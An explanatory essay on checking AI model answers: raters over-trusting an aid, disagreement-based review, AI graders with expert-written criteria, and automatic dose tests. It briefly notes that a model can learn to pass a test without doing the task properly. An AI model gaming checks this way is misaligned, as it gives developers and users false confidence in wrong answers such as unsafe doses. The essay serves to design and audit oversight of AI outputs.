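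Students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, an average of 88.7 compared with 83.7 without it. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid didn't announce, while students without it missed 0.18. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directions, although they knew their other instruments were always accurate. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. A warning that the assistant makes mistakes may therefore not be enough.

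With this trade-off, raters could become more accurate on average while approving more dangerous answers. This could happen if the assistant catches many harmless spelling mistakes but misses a few dangerously high doses. A developer should measure how many errors raters catch when the assistant misses them, and weight each error by the harm it could do.

More recent studies, including *Bias in the Loop* and the face-matching experiment, also found that people can leave an AI's errors uncorrected. An assistant that only opens the right page of a drug reference might avoid some of this, because it makes checking easier but leaves the judgment to the rater.

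Another option is to let a person and an AI judge separately, and call in a second person only when they disagree. If each person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the final verdict is right in

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.29 × 0.80 ≈ 91%

of cases. The 0.29 is the chance that the first person and the AI disagree, so the method needs an average of 1.29 human judgments per pair. If polish misleads both of them on the same pairs, they will agree on wrong answers that no second person ever sees.

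### AI graders, written criteria and automatic tests

Developers can also use an AI grader instead of people to judge individual answers. An expert writes criteria for a question, such as the correct maximum dose and the conditions under which it changes, and the grader applies them to every answer. If writing the criteria takes half an hour and checking one answer takes six minutes, this saves expert time after the fifth answer. OpenAI used written criteria in its experiment with beneficial behaviour.

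Criteria make the expert's care reusable, but they also repeat the expert's mistakes. A pharmacist who misreads a dose while rating an answer spoils one label, but the same mistake in a criterion spoils the score of every answer to that question, so it makes sense for a second expert to check the criteria for dangerous questions. Criteria can also omit something important, such as a drug the user mentioned in passing, and a grader that follows them literally will not penalise an answer for ignoring it.

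Automatic tests are cheaper still where a computer can check the answer. A program can compare a dose with a database entry, and confident wording won't affect the result. But a test covers only what its designer included, and a model can learn to pass it without doing the task properly, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. A dose test could have this weakness if it checked the number but not whether it applied to a child.

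An AI grader without written criteria relies on the standards it learned in training. Nvidia's grader, which learned partly from votes on a public website, could favour polished answers that the voters hadn't checked. Replacing hurried raters with a grader trained on hurried ratings would make the judgments faster and more consistent, but not more careful. A grader given written criteria and a drug reference can draw on the care that went into them, but only on the points they cover.

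AI graders can still be better than a hurried crowd. Gemma 3 agreed with experts far more than crowdworkers did on whether a summary was consistent with its source. But it could compare the summary with the source text, while a grader judging a dose without a reference has to rely on what it learned in training.

Developers can test a grader with planted errors, much as they would test a person. They can give it the same wrong dose in a plain answer and a polished one, with and without a reference. These tests cost little, so developers can run thousands before relying on the grader. They should repeat the tests during training, because the assistant may start making kinds of errors that the grader wasn't tested on at first. Experts should also keep judging a random sample of the assistant's new answers without seeing the grader's scores.
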